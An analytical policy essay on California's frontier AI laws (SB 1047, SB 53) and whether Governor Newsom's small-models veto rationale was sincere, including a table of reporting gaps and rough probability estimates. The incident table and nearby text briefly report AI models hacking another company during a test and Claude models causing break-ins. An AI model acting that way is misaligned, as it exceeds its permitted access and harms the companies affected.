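New York has adopted California's compute line. Its law began as the RAISE Act, a bill by Assemblyman Alex Bores. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 repeated SB 1047's conditions of 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute. It also covered a model distilled from one of these large models if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53, with the same compute line and a $500 million revenue test.

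The distillation clause covered some small general models without lowering the line for everyone. It would have covered the student model in the earlier hypothetical project, and SB 53 does not clearly cover that model.

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, groups it with California's and New York's as laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey, who argued in 2024 that the veto could lead to more pragmatic policies, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. The institute generally favours light regulation, so its support for a mandatory law carries some weight. His reasoning is also an argument against a fixed compute line, which is a prescriptive rule inside a transparency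 law and has gone out of date because the technology changed faster than the rule.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call SB 53 "a critical first step" in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published on 10 November. They say California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models, prepare for self-improving AI and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They count the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages risk for years.

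Some members of the group are close to the law they assess. Scott Singer, its lead writer, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar worked on the 2025 report that first set out the approach. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, another contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and Dean Ball, who sat on the advisory group and had supported the veto, now works at OpenAI. They know the law well and have some reason to want it to succeed, so their concern about incident reporting carries more weight than their general approval.

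### Is this the gap Newsom described?

The proposals would fix different problems, and four hypothetical events show which proposal would lead to a report to the state. Here, the wider definition includes loss of control that injures nobody, and the lower threshold covers large developers' models trained with at least 10^25 operations.

| Event | SB 53 now | Wider definition only | Line of 10^25 only | Both |
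|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large developer's model, trained with 2×10^26 operations, hacks another company during a test | No, on the state's reading | Yes | No, on the state's reading | Yes |
| The same hack by a large developer's model trained with 5×10^25 operations | No | No | No, on the state's reading | Yes |
| A large developer loses control of a 5×10^25 model and someone is injured | No | No | Yes | Yes |
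| A biology tool trained with 2×10^24 operations helps someone design a pathogen | No | No | No | No |

The Hugging Face case most likely belongs in the top row. OpenAI was almost certainly a large frontier developer, subject to every duty in SB 53, so the compute line covered the right company. The law failed because the legislature wrote a short list of reportable events, which the state read as excluding the hack. Newsom objected that SB 1047 targeted the wrong models, and this case doesn't support that objection.

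The gap in the two middle rows resembles Newsom's complaint, although it contains general-purpose models from some of the richest AI companies. Anthropic's disclosure shows that such models exist. No public incident clearly falls in this gap yet, but the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed might, if the Claude models responsible were among those trained below 10^26.

Newsom's "smaller, specialized" models are in the bottom row, and neither change would cover them. The largest biology-specific models are still at about a tenth of Anthropic's proposed line. At the recent rate of growth, the largest protein language models would reach it in a little under two years, but SB 53 would still exclude most of them as too specialized. Neither company's proposal includes a separate biology threshold like the one in Biden's order.

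Nobody has publicly reported a serious incident with a small specialised model in 2026, but SB 53 does not require anyone to report one.

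## Was the veto argument sincere or a pretext?

Many supporters of SB 1047 barely discussed the danger of small models because they thought Newsom did not believe his own argument. The journalist Kelsey Piper asked whether a single person in California believed it was his real reason. The blog Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous people from the campaign for the bill, reported that no one had opposed it for regulating small models too little. Mowshowitz found only one commentator, Dean Ball, who accepted even some of Newsom's words as genuine. These judgments came soon after the veto, before anyone could see whether Newsom would act on his argument.

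### Three explanations and what each predicts

Newsom may have vetoed the bill mainly because he believed its neglect of small models made it a bad bill. He may instead have vetoed it because of pressure from industry, donors and party leaders, or because he hoped to run for president, and then looked for a respectable reason to give. Or he may have honestly worried about the cost to California's AI industry and added small models as a secondary point.

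Much of the record fits all three. Lobbyists approach a governor whatever he believes, and donors to a Californian governor usually include people from the technology industry. Such facts show that Newsom had other reasons to veto the bill, but not that he acted on them. The explanations differ in what they predict about his behaviour before and after the veto:

| | Small models were the main reason | Politics was the main reason | Cost was the main reason |
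|---|---|---|---|
| Remarks before the veto | Warns about models the bill would miss | Repeats his allies' complaints | Warns about harm to innovation |
| Talks with the bill's author | Asks for wider coverage | Has no need for talks | Asks for lighter duties |
| The next safety bill | Wants small models covered, or points out the gap | Signs once powerful opponents relent | Signs once the duties are light |
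| Later years | Seeks rules for specialised models | Follows donors and public opinion | Accepts rules as their benefits become clearer |

### What Newsom said before the veto

At a May 2024 symposium on generative AI held at his request, Newsom said the state should respond to calls for regulation from people in the industry but that he did not want to overregulate it, according to Lookout, a local news site.

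Newsom made his fullest public remarks on the bill on 17 September, twelve days before the veto, in a conversation with Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, at the company's Dreamforce conference. TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024) quotes him worrying about the bill's "outsized impact" and its "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". He added, "I can't solve for everything". Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) reports that he was weighing demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones, feared for the state's competitiveness, and called some other AI bills on his desk "more surgical".

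None of the published remarks mentions dangerous models that the bill would miss. Mowshowitz accuses Newsom of reversing his complaint, from fearing that the bill would hurt small developers to objecting that it left them alone. The two positions are compatible. Open-source developers mostly feared the rules on modified copies of large models, and someone could share that fear while also worrying about a protein-design tool that no rule covered. "More surgical" also fits the preference for rules on particular uses that Newsom expressed in his veto message. Still, if his main concern was the models the bill would miss, he had a good opportunity to mention them, and he talked about cost instead.

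Newsom also seemed undecided. The Los Angeles Times article *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) describes him backstage at an AI conference, watching two leaders in the field argue about whether he should sign. Days before the veto, he said that with a bill like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was", meaning how persuasive that person had been. He does not sound like someone who had already found a fundamental flaw in the bill. But he could have settled on the small-models argument in the final days, in which case his earlier silence about it is weak evidence of a pretext.

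### Who put pressure on him?

In August 2024 eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom, calling the bill's concerns "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives, published her own letter calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) reports that Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, also wrote to the Speaker of the state Assembly and urged other lawmakers to vote against the bill. Pelosi, who is close to Newsom, praised the veto less than an hour after he announced it.

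Many people saw Pelosi's intervention as an attempt to weaken Wiener, a likely rival to her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi denied it on KQED, saying her position had nothing to do with elections. Her motive matters little here, since a request from a powerful ally puts the same pressure on a governor either way.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist and Newsom confidant, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring, KQED reports. Google and Facebook together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying the state between January and June, but that total covered dozens of policies and the period ended ten weeks before the bill reached Newsom's desk, so it does not show how much they spent trying to persuade him.

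More than half a dozen technology executives and investors also gave over $100,000 each to Newsom's campaign against the attempt to recall him, the Los Angeles Times reports. One was Ron Conway, an investor who fought SB 1047. Astral Codex Ten puts his donation at $200,000 and suggests that Newsom owed him favours. But Politico notes that Conway had also supported Wiener, who wrote the bill anyway. By September 2026 Wiener was running for Pelosi's seat with hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both men had financial support from people in the industry, so donations alone don't prove that Newsom was insincere.

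Supporters also lobbied hard. More than 4,000 people called the governor's office in September, and over 7,000 signed a petition, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Pluribus News reports that more than 125 people in the entertainment industry signed a letter for the bill, and that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the state's labour federation backed it. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed another letter. Californians favoured the bill by 62 per cent to 25 in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on, according to Astral Codex Ten.

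Signing the bill would have been popular, which complicates the idea that Newsom vetoed it simply to help a future run for president. Catie Stewart, a consultant who used to work for Wiener, told Politico that a future presidential candidate would be afraid to anger technology donors. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, gave a more innocent explanation in KQED's *California Blinks*. He said officials in Sacramento could not judge how the bill would affect the AI industry and, after hearing so many warnings, may have thought a veto was safer.

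Newsom used some of the opponents' language in his veto letter. Like Pelosi, he called the bill well-intentioned, and like the eight members of Congress, he contrasted demonstrable risks with speculative ones, though many politicians use such phrases. But the accounts of the lobbying mention nobody who asked him to veto the bill because small models can be more dangerous. An adviser may have suggested that argument out of conviction, or a drafter may have wanted a reason that didn't sound like industry's. Politico, KQED and the Los Angeles Times do not report who proposed it.

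### Did Newsom usually side with the industry?

His other decisions that autumn are mixed evidence. He signed SB 976, which restricts "addictive" social media feeds for children, over the opposition of the trade group NetChoice and of the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google, Apple and Meta. But he also vetoed a bill requiring a human operator in heavy self-driving trucks, for the second year running. And he took part in a deal that dropped a bill to make Google and Meta pay news publishers, in favour of a much cheaper programme partly funded by the state.

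This pattern fits the cost explanation well. Newsom accepted limits on what finished products may do to children but resisted rules he thought would slow a technology in which California led. The pattern fits the political explanation less well, because large companies opposed SB 976 too. But protecting children is popular, and a calculating governor might have signed the bill for that reason.

Judging by several of the AI laws he signed that month, Newsom probably did believe that the state should regulate how AI is used, including uses of small models. SB 1120 regulates how health insurers use AI to decide whether care is necessary, and AB 3030 requires health care providers to disclose when generative AI wrote a message to a patient about their care. Both apply to models of any size. But neither deals with the kind of catastrophe that SB 1047 was meant to prevent, and his support for rules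 on use doesn't show that he vetoed the bill because it left out small models.

Wiener told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his office while the bill was moving through the legislature. By contrast, Newsom said he had offered several amendments to the truck bill before vetoing it. If Wiener's account is complete, it counts against both the small-models explanation and the cost explanation, since either concern would have given Newsom a reason to ask for changes. His account is the best evidence that politics was the main reason, but he was the bill's disappointed author, and an undecided governor would also have had little to propose.

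### Does SB 53 expose the argument as a pretext?

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. This raises the question of why he accepted a threshold in 2025 that he had objected to in 2024.

The best argument that Newsom's objection was sincere is that SB 53, which he later signed, mainly requires disclosure, so a badly placed threshold does less harm. A governor who objected in 2024 to strict duties on the wrong models could consistently accept light duties on the same models.

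This defends Newsom's complaint about burden but not his complaint about false security. SB 53 leaves out small specialised models just as SB 1047 did, so if Newsom worried that the public would trust an incomplete law, he should have worried about this one too. Instead, he wrote in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) that the law ensured Californians could have "greater confidence that frontier AI models are responsibly developed and deployed". He did not mention the danger of misplaced confidence, which he had raised against SB 1047, or discuss thresholds or small models.

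Newsom could still have believed his argument in 2024. A governor can sign or veto a bill but cannot rewrite it, and he may have settled for an incomplete law in SB 53 because Congress had passed nothing. But he had some influence over SB 53 before it reached his desk. Politico's *Newsom suggests he will sign major California AI bill* (2025) reports that Wiener consulted the administration, and *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) quotes Wiener thanking Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation". In his signing message, Newsom also asked the legislature to keep the law aligned with any future federal standards, and he could have asked for rules on specialised models as well.

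Newsom may also have changed his mind. The experts he appointed told him in June 2025 that compute could serve as a first filter, and a sincere critic could have found that persuasive. But they did not conclude that small models were safe, so their advice gave him no reason to stop worrying about them.

SB 53 therefore counts against the view that small models were Newsom's main reason. It is much weaker evidence on whether his reason was cost or politics, because either motive would lead him to sign a lighter bill with weaker opposition. According to Politico, the major AI laboratories did not publicly oppose SB 53, and Anthropic backed it. In KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, a Meta spokesperson calls the law a positive step. Signing still carried political risk, because the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet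 opposed the bill, and Government Technology's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reports that some of the industry's largest names spent millions on a late campaign against it. Five days before signing, Newsom said of an unnamed bill on his desk, "We worked with industry, but we didn't submit to industry", according to Bloomberg Law's *California Gov. Newsom Endorses More Oversight of AI Sector* (2025).

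Newsom's signing of SB 53 is also evidence against the harshest version of the pretext theory, which held that his promise of future legislation was insincere too. The supporters of SB 1047 had some reason for suspicion. Fei-Fei Li, the first expert he named to his advisory group, had publicly opposed the bill and had an AI start-up of her own. Teri Olle of Economic Security California, one of the bill's sponsors, doubted that the group would produce "anything meaningful". Li replied that leaders of large technology companies had the same conflict of interest and more influence. The group reported in less than nine months, and Wiener based SB 53 on its work.

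Newsom also vetoed a bill on chatbots for children and later signed another. On 13 October 2025 he vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless certain harmful conduct was not foreseeable. He said its prohibitions were too broad and promised to work with legislators on the subject in 2026 (DLA Piper, 2025). In September 2026 he signed SB 1119, which requires independent child-safety audits of such chatbots (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). He has kept his promises to return to a subject, but he objected to AB 1064 only for going too far, whereas he had also faulted SB 1047 for leaving out smaller models.

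### Did he ever seek rules for small specialised models?

Newsom came closest to acting on his objection on 9 September 2026, when he signed two laws on outside assessment of AI. According to the trade publication CIO Dive, SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems and models, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Published summaries of the two laws do not mention a compute threshold, so the makers of a small biological design tool could presumably have it assessed. In that respect, SB 813 is closer than SB 53 to Newsom's demand that the state judge a system's "actual risks".

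But the framework is voluntary, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A developer who does not want to know whether a tool could help design a pathogen can decline an assessment. McNerney wrote the bill, drawing on a recommendation from Newsom's expert group, and his announcement does not suggest that Newsom asked for it to cover small models. Newsom's executive order that month did not mention biological design tools.

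Newsom could have asked legislators for a binding rule at any point in those two years, and his own argument gave him a reason to. His failure to ask is stronger evidence of a pretext than his silence in September 2024, because it lasted longer and came after researchers had rated particular biological tools as worrying. Although such a rule would have been hard to pass, he could easily have asked for one.

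### What did his office say in 2026?

On the day Newsom signed the auditing laws, Mission Local published an article in which Wiener and others called the 2024 veto a mistake. Wiener believed SB 1047 would have covered OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. He said critics had dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers", and added, "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong." Nathan Calvin, whose organisation had co-sponsored SB 1047, said the bill would have let the state start work on mandatory audits. A former OpenAI employee estimated the bill would have sped up California's AI policy by about two years.

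Newsom's spokeswoman Tara Gallegos, asked about incidents, replied that the question ignored his signing of SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Her answer didn't mention small models, but that is weak evidence about his motives in 2024 because the question wasn't about them. If being open to revision excuses the gaps in SB 53, it should have counted at least as much in favour of SB 1047, the bill he vetoed, because a state agency could have revised its compute threshold without a new law.

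Wiener's criticism doesn't settle the question of motive either. He was campaigning for Congress partly on AI safety, and if he is right about Hugging Face, that shows the veto did harm, not that Newsom was insincere. Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed the bill, told Mission Local that they had no regrets, and Khanna still wanted federal regulation instead.

### How confident can anyone be?

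The strength of this evidence can be estimated roughly, using judgements rather than measurements. The estimate assumes even odds at the start that the small-models argument was Newsom's main reason. It also assumes that a governor with that motive had a 50 per cent chance of mentioning the gap in his published remarks before the veto, and that a governor with another motive had a 10 per cent chance. Newsom didn't mention it, which multiplies the odds by 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56.

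Now suppose that Newsom had a 60 per cent chance of mentioning the gap when he signed SB 53 if his argument was sincere, and a 5 per cent chance if it was a pretext. His silence then multiplies the odds that he was sincere by 0.4 ÷ 0.95, or 0.42, which lowers them to about 0.23 to 1, a probability of 19 per cent. If the chances that he would seek a binding rule for specialised models by late 2026 were 70 per cent and 5 per cent, his failure to do so lowers the probability to 7 per cent. These two facts overlap, because a governor who had dropped the subject by 2025 was unlikely to take it up later, so a fair estimate lies between 7 and 19 per cent. Newsom would therefore probably not have signed SB 1047 even if it had also covered small models.

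The evidence is much weaker for deciding whether cost or politics motivated Newsom. Cost is slightly better supported, because he expressed the same worry from May 2024 onwards and signed some laws that trade groups opposed, but a mixture is more likely than either alone. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, pointed out to Politico that the industry drives the sharpest swings in California's income tax revenue. A governor who depends on that revenue has both an honest and a political reason to protect the industry, and he may not distinguish them himself.

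These estimates also don't show whether Newsom thought his claim was true. He could easily have believed that small models might become dangerous without caring enough to veto a bill over it. Politicians often add a true but secondary reason to a decision they have already made.

### Can a pretext still be a good argument?

Whether small models can be as dangerous as large ones depends on what the models can do, not on why Newsom vetoed the bill. His sincerity has no bearing on the Global Risk Index's red rating of 13 biological tools or on how much compute Anthropic's leading models needed. Supporters of SB 1047 showed that he probably had other reasons for the veto, but that doesn't show that the bill covered the right models.

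Newsom cited no evidence for his claim about small models, so its only support is what others have found since. His motive would matter more if he had asked the public to take his word for it, for instance by citing a confidential briefing about a dangerous small model. Knowing his motive is more useful for judging what a different bill could have achieved. Piper predicted that he would have vetoed a more comprehensive bill too, and his record since then suggests she was right. Adding a rule for biological tools in the summer of 2024 might have improved SB 1047, but it probably would not have prevented the veto.
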